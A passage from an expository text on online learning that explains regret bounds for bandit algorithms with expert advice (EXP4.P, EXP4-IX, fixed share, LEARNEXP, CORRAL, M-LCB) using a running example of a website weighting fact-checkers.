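$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p_{\min}}{2}\left(\hat y_{t,i} + \hat v_{t,i}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{KT}}\right)\right), \qquad \hat v_{t,i} = \sum_a \frac{\xi_{t,i}(a)}{q_t(a)}.$$

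The algorithm also keeps every action's probability at or above $p_{\min} = \sqrt{\ln N/(KT)}$.

The term with $\hat v_{t,i}$ is the bonus, and it is large for experts who recommend actions the website rarely takes. With the 16 checkers, the uniform expert that EXP4.P requires, and $\delta$ = 1%, a checker who backs an action the website takes with probability 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.12. If that probability is 0.05, the bonus is 1.2. Checkers who back rarely taken actions therefore gain weight until the website has tried those actions more often.

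The size of the bonus comes from the proof. The error in an expert's estimated reward is zero on average, and in each round its variance is at most $\hat v_{t,i}$. An inequality for sums of such errors shows that the estimate plus the bonuses (and a fixed allowance) falls below the expert's true total with a probability of at most $\delta/N$. With $N$ experts, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most $\delta$. So with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ the algorithm underrates nobody, and its regret is at most

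$$6\sqrt{KT\ln(N/\delta)}.$$

Lowering the failure probability $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% raises the bound by only 27%. The factor of 6, however, makes it large. In the example, the bound is 732 for 1,000 headlines, on which the largest possible loss is 1,000.

Keeping a minimum probability also wastes some decisions. Uniform exploration, the simplest method, nearly doubles the probability of an action that was already at the minimum. Brendan McMahan and Matthew Streeter suggested a better method in 2009, which Beygelzimer and colleagues later adapted. It raises only the probabilities that are below the minimum and takes the difference from the others.

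### Clicks on the Yahoo! front page

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested EXP4.P on records from the Yahoo! front page, which highlighted one news article per visit. From 1 to 9 May 2009, Yahoo! picked this article at random for part of its traffic. The records cover more than 41 million visits and 253 articles, with about 21 available at any time. Because the choices were random, the researchers could estimate without bias how often users would have clicked if an algorithm had chosen instead.

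The researchers described each user by five clusters of similar users, and each expert in this test was a rule that assigned one article to each cluster. With 21 articles, there were $21^5$, or about 4.1 million, experts. Each expert's weight is a product of five numbers, one per cluster, so the algorithm only had to store about 105 numbers.

The test split visits into a learning bucket and a deployment bucket. In the learning bucket, the algorithm explored and updated its weights. In the deployment bucket, the portal showed whatever looked best so far and collected no feedback. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random choice. *ε-greedy* is a simpler method that usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one.

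| | Learning | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| EXP4.P | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| EXP4 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| ε-greedy | 1.38 | 1.43 |

The rule EXP4.P learned got the most clicks in deployment, 8% more than EXP4's, probably because EXP4.P had explored more. But the theorem limits regret during learning, when EXP4.P did worst and barely beat random choice. If these rates held for any split of the traffic, the portal would have to put at least 60% of its visits in the deployment bucket for EXP4.P to get more clicks overall than ε-greedy. The test also gives only one figure per algorithm, so it cannot show how often EXP4 has a bad run.

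*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) still uses EXP4.P as the master algorithm that combines several candidate models. Like EXP4, EXP4.P needs one weight per expert unless the experts have a suitable structure. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) avoids this for very large sets of rules. The algorithm's running time grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, and its regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible. But the contexts must come from a fixed random source that the algorithm can sample, and the adversary must fix the losses in advance.

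### EXP4-IX: a small constant in the denominator

Most researchers believed that a high-probability bound required deliberate random choices, typically about $\sqrt{KT}$ of them. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that it doesn't. *EXP4-IX* is EXP4 without uniform exploration and with one change to the estimated loss of the chosen action:

$$\tilde\ell_t(A_t) = \frac{\ell_t(A_t)}{q_t(A_t) + \gamma}.$$

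The constant $\gamma$ is half the learning rate, or 0.026 in the running example. It lowers the estimate by only 5% for an action with probability 0.5. For the unlucky headline with probability 0.001, the estimate drops from 200 to 7.3, and the website loses about 12 headlines instead of 333.

The loss estimates are now too low on average, especially for rare actions. Those actions therefore look better than they are, and the website tries them a little more often. This is the "implicit exploration" that IX stands for. EXP4.P's bonus has the same effect, but EXP4-IX needs neither a minimum probability nor a uniform expert.

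With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{2KT\ln N} + \left(\sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\ln N}} + 1\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

This holds for every $\delta$ at once, so the website doesn't have to choose one in advance. For 16 checkers and two actions, the guarantees compare as follows:

| | Regret at most, 1,000 rounds | Regret at most, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| EXP4, on average | 105 | 3,330 |
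| EXP4-IX, in at least 99% of runs | 417 | 13,000 |
| EXP4.P, in at least 99% of runs | 732 | 23,100 |

Neu's experiment used the version without experts, EXP3-IX, on ten actions over a million rounds. Eight of the actions had an average loss of 0.5 and one had 0.4. The tenth averaged 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so an algorithm that had stopped choosing it would do badly. Over 50 runs at each of many learning rates, EXP3-IX did much better than EXP3.P, the counterpart of EXP4.P, and handled the change far more reliably than plain EXP3. In several experiments Neu's algorithms still took every action roughly $\sqrt T$ times, although nothing forced them to. It remains unclear whether a minimum of this kind is unavoidable.

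The best high-probability regret bound is larger against an adversary that reacts to the learner. Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026) showed this in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* for ordinary bandits without experts, when $\delta$ is small and the game is long. The best bound is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(1/\delta)}$ against an oblivious adversary and $\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$ against an adaptive one, and they proved that the adaptive bound can't be of lower order. With ten actions and $\delta$ = 1%, the adaptive bound is about 22% larger, ignoring constants.

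### How low can regret go?

The *minimax regret* is the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee against every adversary. Analyzing an algorithm gives an upper bound on this value, and constructing a hard adversary gives a lower bound. For bandits with expert advice, the best known upper and lower bounds did not match for more than twenty years.

Satyen Kale lowered the upper value in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (2013), a study of aggregators that may ask only some of the experts in each round. If they ask everyone, and there are more experts than actions, Kale's bound is of order

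$$\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)},$$

where EXP4 has $\ln N$. The logarithm should shrink as $K$ approaches $N$, because when each expert backs a different action the problem is just an ordinary bandit, which needs no logarithm. To achieve this, Kale replaced the exponential weights with *PolyINF*, in which an expert's weight falls as a power of the estimated loss. Experts with bad records keep more weight than under EXP4.

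The gain is almost entirely theoretical. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of $2\sqrt{eKT(2+\ln(N/K))}$ for a closely related algorithm. For 16 checkers, two actions and 1,000 headlines, the bound is 298, nearly three times EXP4's 105. When experts outnumber actions, the new bound is lower than EXP4's only with more than about 53,000 experts and tens of thousands of actions.

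In 2016, Yevgeny Seldin and Gábor Lugosi raised the lower bound on regret to the order of $\sqrt{TK\ln N/\ln K}$. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* outlines the construction. The adversary sets $m = \ln N/\ln K$ separate bandit problems, each with its own best action, and the panel has one expert for every combination of best actions. With four actions and three problems, that takes $4^3 = 64$ experts, one of whom is right about all three. The website has to solve each problem from scratch. If each problem lasts $T/m$ rounds, the regret is about $\sqrt{KT/m}$ per problem and $\sqrt{KTm}$ in total.

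Seldin and Lugosi conjectured that their bound was exact. For 100 actions and a million experts, their bound is about $17\sqrt T$ and Kale's is $30\sqrt T$, ignoring constants, so one of them had to be far from exact.

Two 2024 papers found that Kale's bound was right for aggregators with limited access to the advice. Ito's *On the Minimax Regret for Contextual Linear Bandits and Multi-Armed Bandits* considers an aggregator that must pick an expert before seeing that round's advice. The paper by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues adds a second restriction, that the aggregator afterwards sees only the advice of experts who gave the chosen action some probability. Both prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$. The bound applies to EXP4 and PolyINF, since both can work by drawing an expert according to weight. It does not apply to an aggregator that reads the advice first and, say, picks the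 action most checkers agree on.

In November 2025, Chase, Ito and Mehalel proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that reading the advice first doesn't help either. The minimax regret over all algorithms is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$.

### One good checker in a crowd

In the proof, one expert is slightly better than the others, who guess, and the learner doesn't know which one it is. Suppose there are 64 checkers in four teams of 16, and each team has its own two actions, for eight actions in total. In every round, one of each team's actions has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. Every checker chooses between the team's two actions by tossing a coin, except for one, who recommends the action with loss 0 with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$. A website that takes the other teams' actions loses $\varepsilon$ more per round on average than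 that checker, so it has to find the right team to keep its regret low.

Taking one of a team's two actions reveals which was right, and therefore how all 16 members did. At first, though, a lucky member can do as well as a skilled one. After $m$ rounds, the luckiest of $n$ coin-tossers has about $\sqrt{m\ln n/2}$ more correct answers than average, while the skilled checker has about $\varepsilon m$ more. The skilled checker therefore stands out only once $m$ reaches about $\ln n/(2\varepsilon^2)$, which is roughly 555 rounds for a team of 16 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

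While examining one team, the website learns nothing about the other three, so it has to examine the teams one by one, which takes about 2,200 rounds in all. With $k$ teams of $n$ checkers, the search takes on the order of $k\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The adversary makes $\varepsilon$ just small enough that the search would take longer than the game's $T$ rounds. The website then loses about $\varepsilon T$, which is on the order of $\sqrt{Tk\ln n}$. With about $K/2$ teams of $2N/K$ checkers, the loss is on the order of $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$.

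Chase and colleagues prove the step about luck and skill rigorously, using a bound from Ito's paper. It limits the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between a team with a skilled checker and a team without one, which measures how easily one can tell the two teams apart from data. After $m$ rounds the divergence is at most $((1+4\varepsilon^2)^m - 1)/n$, which stays small until $m$ is of order $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$.

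Their own contribution handles aggregators that read the advice before choosing an action. If every team gave fresh advice in every round, such an aggregator could wait and test a team only when its advice was especially revealing, for instance when nearly all its members agreed. So the adversary keeps a team's advice fixed until the website takes one of the team's actions, and only then draws new advice at random. The aggregator then gains nothing by waiting, and each team becomes a separate problem of the same difficulty. The adversary has to be adaptive because when it changes the advice depends on what the website does.

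The theorem requires at least twice as many experts as actions and at least $K\ln(N/K)$ rounds. In shorter games, regret proportional to $T$ is unavoidable, and for panels with fewer experts than actions, the least possible regret was already known to be of order $\sqrt{TN}$. The constant in the theorem is so small that, for 65 experts, nine actions and a million rounds, the proof shows only that some adversary can force a regret of about 0.014. The theorem therefore establishes how the least possible regret grows, but gives almost no information about its size for a given panel.

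The question is still open against an oblivious adversary, where the best lower bound for an unrestricted aggregator dates from 2016. Chase and colleagues conjecture that the higher bound also holds in this case, and that the oblivious adversary in Ito's paper would be enough to prove it.

### Panels that are easier than the worst case

A website can't avoid the worst-case regret by switching algorithms, and could reduce it only slightly. For 16 checkers and two actions, $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$ is only about 15% more than $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$. The website's regret can be much lower if its own problem is easier than the worst case.

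The problem is easier when the checkers agree. The bound for similar experts by Eldowa and colleagues originally required fixed advice. It now has a version for advice that changes from round to round, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues improve on it. Both bounds replace $K$ with the average *chi-squared capacity* of the advice, a measure of disagreement that is never more than $K-1$. If each checker names one of two actions, the capacity is 0 when the panel is unanimous and 1 when even one checker dissents. A panel that is unanimous on three headlines out of four therefore has an average capacity of 0.25, and its bound is half that of a panel that is never unanimous.

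The algorithm of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues doesn't need the average in advance. But its proven bound has a constant of about 100, so it still guarantees nothing for these 16 checkers after 10,000 headlines.

*Adaptive Learning Rate for Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (2024) gives an algorithm for expert advice whose regret is close to EXP4's limit against an adversary, and much lower if the losses come from a fixed random process in which one expert is clearly the best. The website doesn't need to know which situation it is in.

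Some other kinds of easy data don't help under bandit feedback. In *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016) proved, for bandits without experts, that the worst-case regret is no better even if the same action is best in every round. They also proved that no regret bound can shrink in proportion to the range of the losses. Both improvements are possible under full feedback, where AdaHedge's bound, for example, does shrink with the range of the losses.

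## Experts whose skill changes or who learn, 1998 to 2026

Regret against the best single expert is a sensible measure only if the experts' skill stays about the same. Fact-checkers get tired, move to subjects they know less well, or improve with practice. If Ana is the best checker in the first half of the year and Ben in the second, neither looks good over the whole year. An aggregator can then match either of them over the year and still follow the worse one half the time.

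How well an aggregator can deal with this depends on whether its own choices cause the change. Ana may get tired whatever the website does with her ratings, and a small change to Hedge handles that well. But if a new checker learns the truth only about the headlines on which the website followed him, he can improve only when the website picks him, and the problem becomes much harder.

### Fixed share

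Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced *fixed share* in 1995 and published the full analysis in 1998. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes their benchmark, which splits the rounds into segments, assigns an expert to each, and adds up the experts' losses on their own segments. Tracking regret compares the aggregator's loss with that of the best such sequence with at most $m$ switches. The aggregator has to find both the segments and the experts as it goes along.

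The algorithm adds one step to Hedge. After the usual update has produced new shares $\bar p_{t,i}$, the aggregator takes a small fraction $\sigma$ of the total weight and divides it equally among all $N$ experts:

$$p_{t+1,i} = (1-\sigma)\,\bar p_{t,i} + \frac{\sigma}{N}.$$

No expert's share can then fall to practically nothing, so an expert who improves can recover quickly.

Suppose Ana has a loss of 0.2 on each of the first 500 headlines and 0.5 on each of the next 500, and Ben has the reverse. The learning rate is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.002, so each checker receives 0.1% of the total weight after every headline. The table shows Ben's share of the weight.

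| Before headline | Hedge | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 501 | practically 0 | 0.7% |
| 511 | practically 0 | 5% |
| 521 | practically 0 | 21% |
| 551 | practically 0 | 95% |
| 951 | 0.06% | 99% |
| **Total loss after 1,000** | **350** | **212** |

Hedge weights experts by their total loss since the beginning. After 500 headlines Ana's total loss is 150 lower than Ben's. Ben then makes up 0.3 per headline, so he needs another 500 to catch up, and Hedge follows Ana almost to the end. Ana and Ben each lose 350 and Hedge loses about the same, so its ordinary regret is close to zero. Following Ana and then Ben would have lost only 200, so its tracking regret is about 150. Changing the learning rate doesn't help, since a very low one gives the plain average, which also loses 350.

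With fixed share, it takes 29 headlines after the switch for Ben's share of the weight to pass one half, and the tracking regret is about 12. Most of that regret comes from the switch itself. The rest comes from always keeping some weight on the weaker checker, which adds about 0.002 per headline here.

#### The bound

*Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) describes fixed share as exponential weighting over all sequences of experts, with specially chosen starting weights. With 16 checkers and 1,000 headlines, about 9 trillion sequences have exactly three switches. Fixed share gives the same result as running Hedge on all possible sequences, but it stores only 16 weights.

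This makes the bound easy to derive. Hedge's $\ln N$ comes from each expert's starting weight of $1/N$. A sequence with $m$ switches starts with at least

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\sigma}{N}\right)^{m}(1-\sigma)^{T-1-m},$$

so the logarithm of one over this number takes the place of $\ln N$. With $\sigma = m/(T-1)$, the result is

$$\text{tracking regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\left((m+1)\ln N + m\ln\frac{eT}{m}\right)}.$$

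This is of order $\sqrt{Tm\ln(NT)}$, the form in which *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* gives it. For mixable losses, such as the squared loss, the order is only $m\ln(NT)$. For 16 checkers and 1,000 headlines:

| Switches | Tracking regret at most, losses between 0 and 1 | Tracking regret at most, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 82 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 126 | 16 |
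| 10 | 208 | 43 |

The website has to guess roughly how often the best checker changes. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) shows that under logarithmic loss, the extra loss grows only logarithmically with time if $\sigma$ matches the actual rate of switching. If the best checker never changes but the website still shares 0.2% of the weight after every headline, the extra loss grows in proportion to $T$.

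#### Experts who return

If three of 36 checkers take turns being best, with 20 switches between them, the bound for fixed share includes $\ln 36$ for each of the 21 segments, or 75 in total, even when a segment's best checker has been best before. Yoav Freund asked in 2000 for an efficient method that takes advantage of a small group of recurring experts. Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth answered in 2001 with *mixing past posteriors*, which keeps a table of all earlier weight distributions and mixes a little of each into the current one. A checker who once had a high weight therefore regains some of it. The bound includes $\ln 36$ only once for each of the three checkers, or 11 in total, plus a term for recording when each of them was best.

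### Learning from every outcome

Hedge's bound can apply unchanged even when an expert learns. Suppose the website tells Ana the truth about every headline, whether or not it followed her, and she learns equally from all of them. Her ratings then don't depend on what the website did before, so her recorded total loss equals the loss she would have had if the website had always followed her.

In *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, the experts are statistical models with different settings, and each model updates itself on every data point. The aggregator adjusts the models' weights as they learn, and fixed share is an optional step.

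How well a learning expert predicts depends on which past outcomes it learns from. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Freezing and Sleeping*, consider an expert who predicts the next outcome from the frequencies it has seen. If such an expert sees 100 real headlines, then 100 altered ones, then 100 real ones, its probability that the next headline is real is 0.99 after the first block, 0.5 after the second and 0.67 after the third. Its predictions are very bad in the second block and mediocre in the third. If it kept separate memories for the two types of block, it would start the third at 0.99.

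Koolen and van Erven give an algorithm that competes with experts who learn only from their own segments. It has two versions, which differ in how an expert skips the data in between. A *frozen* expert resumes exactly where it stopped, which suits a television show interrupted by commercials, because the story pauses too. A *sleeping* expert knows that time has passed, which suits a viewer who changes channels and later returns, because the story has moved on.

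The algorithm has to know the expert's internal structure. Nobody can work out from Ana's ratings alone what she would have said if she had seen only headlines about health, and she probably couldn't either.

### Learning only when chosen

Now suppose the website follows one checker on each headline and only that checker learns the result. Dev, a beginner, would become the best member of the panel after 200 headlines of practice. Early on he makes many mistakes, so an algorithm such as EXP3 soon stops choosing him, and without more practice he doesn't improve.

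The regret bound still holds because it compares the website's loss with the loss of the advice Dev actually gave. The website has low regret, but Dev's advice was poor because the website kept him from getting the practice he needed to improve.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret to deal with situations like this. Let $i_t$ be the expert the aggregator follows in round $t$, and let the loss $\ell_t$ depend on the whole history of choices. Standard regret compares the aggregator's loss with

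$$\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_{t-1},\,i),$$

which is the loss of switching to expert $i$ in round $t$ after the history that really happened. Policy regret uses

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(i,\dots,i,\,i),$$

which is the loss if the aggregator had followed expert $i$ from the start. Arora and colleagues point out that the first sum describes a strange situation, in which everyone reacts to the aggregator's real choices while it secretly makes different ones. An algorithm can even lower its standard regret by making its competitors look bad.

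Their proof that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret takes only a few lines. Suppose the website chooses Ana first with probability at least one half. The adversary sets every loss after round 1 to 1 if the website chose Ana first, and to 0 otherwise. Over 1,000 headlines, the website loses about 500 or more on average, whereas it would have lost nothing by always following Ben. Yet the standard regret is zero, because all the checkers have the same loss in any round.

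This adversary's losses always depend on the first choice. If the losses depend only on the last few choices, the algorithm can compensate by following the same expert for a whole block of rounds and treating the block as a single round. Suppose Ana does poor work for five headlines after the website overrules her. In a block of 50, only the first five results are distorted. If the original algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the policy regret of the block version grows like $T^{2/3}$. For three checkers, 10,000 headlines and a five-headline memory, the best block length is about 53, and the bound on policy regret is about 2,900, compared with a bound of 257 on EXP3's standard regret. But the memory of an expert who learns isn't limited to five headlines, since what Dev missed in the first week may still affect him at the end of the year.

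### Why no aggregator can succeed unaided

Arora and colleagues allowed any reaction to the aggregator's choices. Singla, Hassani and Krause (2017) showed in *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* that experts who learn in a reasonable way are no easier to handle, even when the losses are fixed in advance and an expert runs Hedge.

The example has two experts, Ana and Ben. Ana uses Hedge to choose between two methods for judging headlines, A and B, while Ben has only one method and never changes. Ana finds out how both her methods would have done when the website follows her, but finds out nothing when it follows Ben. The table gives a version with 1,200 headlines and shows each method's loss per headline.

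| Headlines | Ana, method A | Ana, method B | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 301–600 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.485 |
| 601–1,100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 1,101–1,200 | 0 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |

The adversary chooses at random among three sequences of losses. The table shows the first. The second matches the first up to headline 600 and the third matches it up to headline 300, after which the website can't make up for earlier losses. The website can't tell which sequence it is in until they diverge. The argument below leaves out terms that grow more slowly than $T$.

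1. *Headlines 1 to 300.* Ana soon settles on method B and loses 0.5 per headline, slightly less than Ben. The website has to follow her almost every time, because otherwise its regret would be too high if this were the third sequence.
2. *Headlines 301 to 600.* Ben is now better than Ana's method B by 0.015 per headline. By headline 600 his total is 298.5, compared with 300 for someone who used method B throughout. If this is the second sequence, Ben is the best expert, and the website has to save at least 1.5 to keep up with him. This means following him on at least 100 headlines.
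3. *Ana's blind spot.* Ana therefore misses at least 100 of the 300 headlines on which method A was perfect. After headline 300, A was 150 behind B. Seeing all 300 results would have brought the two methods level, but Ana has seen at most 200, so in her records A is still at least 50 behind.
4. *Headlines 601 to 1,100.* Both methods do equally well, and her records don't change.
5. *Headlines 1,101 to 1,200.* Method A is perfect again, but it gains only 0.5 per headline on B, so Ana needs all 100 headlines to notice. She keeps using B and loses 0.5 each time.

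Method A would have lost 550 over the whole game. If the website had always followed Ana, she would have seen every result, and her loss would have been close to 550. The website loses at least 595.5, so its regret is at least 45.5. These quantities grow in proportion to the length of the game, so the regret is always at least $91/2400$, or about 0.038, per headline.

An aggregator can avoid this loss only by doing badly on one of the other two sequences, even if it can see the losses of all the methods and knows exactly how Ana learns. This is because Ana learns from a distorted sample of headlines and doesn't know what she missed.

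Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, proved a similar result with a more artificial example. Each of their two experts tries one action in the first round and uses the result to decide what to do for the rest of the game. The aggregator can follow only one of them in that round, so the other never gets the result it needs and has to guess from then on.

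### LEARNEXP: withholding feedback

The remedy of Singla and colleagues, *LEARNEXP*, is to let every expert learn equally often. It chooses experts much as EXP3 does, with a little uniform exploration, so that expert $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of at least $\eta/N$. The aggregator then tosses a biased coin to decide whether the chosen expert may see the result. The probability that the expert may see it is $\eta/(N p_i)$, so the overall probability that expert $i$ learns from a given round is

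$$p_i\cdot\frac{\eta}{N p_i} = \frac{\eta}{N},$$

which is the same for every expert and in every round. The favourite has a high chance of being chosen and a low chance of seeing the result.

In the example, Ana would see a random sample from all four periods in the right proportions. Method A would be roughly level with B by headline 600, and in a long enough game Ana would switch to A soon after it became better.

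The price is slower learning. Suppose an expert's own regret after $n$ rounds of learning grows like $n^b$, where $b$ is 1/2 for typical algorithms such as Hedge and EXP3. If the expert learns from only a fraction $\eta/N$ of the rounds, its total regret over the game is about $T^b(N/\eta)^{1-b}$. More exploration reduces this term but adds a regret of about $\eta T$. Balancing the two gives a regret of order

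$$T^{1/(2-b)},$$

or $T^{2/3}$ for $b = 1/2$. Leaving out constants, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$.

For 16 checkers and 1,000 headlines, again ignoring constants, $\eta$ is about 0.25. Each checker would learn the results of only about 16 headlines, and the website would withhold three quarters of all results from all the checkers. The aggregator also has to know a value of $b$ that is valid for the best expert. The proof covers learners whose performance declines smoothly when they get less feedback, a property that Singla and colleagues show for a wide class of standard algorithms. They left open whether regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible in their setting.

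### Reweighted losses: EXP4 over EXP3, and CORRAL

When the learners are computer programs, the aggregator can change the numbers it passes on to them instead of withholding results. The changes correct for the rounds in which it didn't follow a learner's advice.

In 2011, Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and Rémi Munos used EXP3 learners as the experts for EXP4. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present a version in which each learner groups the situations differently. For a website, one learner might keep separate records for each topic and another for each news outlet, and EXP4 would learn which grouping works better. Every learner updates after every round, even if EXP4 took an action to which the learner had given a low probability. To keep its estimates unbiased, the learner divides the loss by EXP4's probability of taking that action, not its own.

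These probabilities must not get too small, so EXP4 has to explore uniformly at a rate $\gamma$. Exploration adds about $\gamma T/2$ to the regret. The learners' own regret is of order $\sqrt{T/\gamma}$, because small probabilities make their estimates noisy. Choosing $\gamma$ to balance the two again gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that this is inherent in the construction.

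Agarwal and colleagues reduced the regret to order $\sqrt T$ with *CORRAL*, which also chooses one learner per round. It sends that learner the loss divided by the probability of choosing it, and sends the others a loss of 0. For example, a learner chosen with probability 0.09 would receive a loss of 0.6 as 6.7. This division makes the range of losses much wider, and most learners do worse as the range grows. CORRAL works for learners that are *stable*, meaning that their regret grows no faster than the largest factor by which their losses are multiplied. (CORVAL, a later method with a similar name, learns to combine experts instead of picking one.)

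Stability alone isn't enough, because the factors can grow exponentially when EXP3 is the aggregator. CORRAL uses a milder rule for setting its probabilities. With a learning rate of 0.05 and two learners, one of which has an estimated total loss 200 higher than the other's, EXP3 would choose the weaker learner about once in 22,000 rounds. CORRAL would choose it about once in 11, so a learner that starts slowly still gets regular practice.

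CORRAL also raises the learning rate for a learner whose probability has fallen below a threshold, so it can react quickly if that learner improves. Each increase is about 16% in a game of 1,000 rounds. Over the whole game, the rate can grow to at most about four times its starting value.

For learners whose regret grows at most in proportion to the correction factors, CORRAL's regret against learner $i$ is of order

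$$\sqrt{NT} + N R_i(T),$$

leaving out logarithms, where $R_i(T)$ is the learner's regret when run alone. So CORRAL can nearly match a learner that was run alone throughout, although the learner got only a fraction of the feedback. But the aggregator has to set its learning rate according to $R_i(T)$, so it needs to know how good the learner it wants to match is. One setting can't be right for all learners at once. The regret also grows polynomially with the number of learners, whereas EXP4's grows only with the logarithm. Agarwal and colleagues left both problems open.

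### Holding learners to a promise

If losses come from a fixed random process, the aggregator can leave the learners' feedback unchanged and instead ask each learner for a *candidate regret bound*, a claim about how fast it will improve, such as "regret after $n$ rounds will be at most $2\sqrt n$". *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) allows some of these claims to be false. Its aggregator plays the learners so that their claimed regrets stay about equal, and it drops any learner that violates its claimed bound.

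*Dynamic balancing*, which Ashok Cutkosky and colleagues published in 2021, follows the same principle. *Causal Bandits* (2024) explains that in each round the method picks the learner with the smallest regret bound so far. It can compete with the best of the learners whose bounds hold, if at least one does.

An aggregator can detect a false promise by comparing experts' losses. Suppose Ana promised an average regret of at most 0.05 after 400 headlines, and her average loss is 0.45. If her promise is true, even the best possible advice loses at least 0.40 on average. If Ben's average loss over many headlines is 0.30, Ana's promise must be false, though a real test also has to allow for luck.

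A learner may do well on average but have just changed its method for the worse. A *smoothing wrapper* guards against this by using one of the learner's earlier decision rules, chosen at random, instead of the latest one. The expected loss is then no more than the learner's average so far. According to a comparison in *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues, 2026), the wrapper gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$ with a version of EXP3 and $\sqrt T$ with CORRAL, for learners with $b = 1/2$.

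### M-LCB: training several experts per round

All these methods train a limited number of learners because the aggregator tries only one action per round. Under full feedback, the website can score all its checkers, so only the cost of training limits how many it can train.

Latypov and colleagues study this situation. Their algorithm, *M-LCB*, first appeared in 2025. In each round, it trains up to $M$ of the $N$ experts and follows one of them. It assumes random losses and a promised regret bound for each expert. This bound is easier to meet than the one in dynamic balancing, because it compares the expert with the best that expert could ever do, not with the best decision available to anyone.

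M-LCB calculates two estimates for each expert. The lower estimate, the average loss so far minus the promised average regret, indicates how good the expert might become with training. The upper estimate, the average loss plus an allowance for luck, indicates how bad the expert might be now. The algorithm trains the $M$ experts with the lowest lower estimates and follows whichever of them has the lowest upper estimate.

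Suppose each checker promises a regret of at most $\sqrt n$ after $n$ rounds of training, and the allowance for luck is $\sqrt{10/n}$.

| | Rounds of training | Average loss | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Ben | 400 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Cleo | 25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.03 |

With $M = 2$, the website trains Cleo and Ana and follows Ana. Cleo's record is worse than Ana's, but she has had so little training that she might still turn out to be the best. Ben has had plenty of training and is unlikely to become good enough.

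If the experts' own regret grows like $n^b$, the regret of M-LCB is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{NT}{M}} + \left(\frac{N}{M}\right)^{1-b} T^b,$$

leaving out logarithms. Latypov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. For $b = 1/2$ both terms equal $\sqrt{NT/M}$, so training four experts per round instead of one halves the regret.

Another test of M-LCB used a dataset about doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, with seven classifiers as experts. When it trained two classifiers per round, its total loss was 6,604, compared with 6,589 for the best single classifier. It did better than the other algorithms in the comparison. No doctors took part, so the test supports the method only for programs that learn at a predictable speed.

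The table compares the methods for experts with $b = 1/2$.

| Method | What the aggregator must know or control | Regret grows like | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP4 over EXP3 | Every learner accepts reweighted losses | $T^{2/3}$ | any |
| LEARNEXP | Can withhold results; knows $b$ | $T^{2/3}$ | fixed in advance |
| CORRAL | Learners accept reweighted losses; knows the regret of the one to match | $\sqrt T$ | any under which that learner is stable |
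| EXP3 with a smoothing wrapper | Can reuse a learner's old decision rules | $T^{2/3}$ | random |
| Dynamic balancing | Has a promised regret bound for each learner | $\sqrt T$ | random |
| M-LCB | Has promised bounds; sees the losses of $M$ experts; can reuse old rules | $\sqrt T$ | random |

### Which assumptions fit people

CORRAL and EXP4 over EXP3 are unsuitable for human experts, who would have to learn from reweighted losses. A fact-checker can't be expected to learn much from being told that a slightly wrong rating had a loss of 6.7 and that the next ten ratings each had a loss of 0, whatever they were. These losses are correct on average, but the checker would have to do the averaging, and would have good reason to ignore them.

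LEARNEXP requires only that the website sometimes withhold a result from its checkers. The website can do this if its own investigators establish the truth and nobody else reports it, but checkers also read the news, so they will often find out anyway. Withholding most of the results from people whose work depends on them would also be hard to justify, especially since there is usually a simpler solution.

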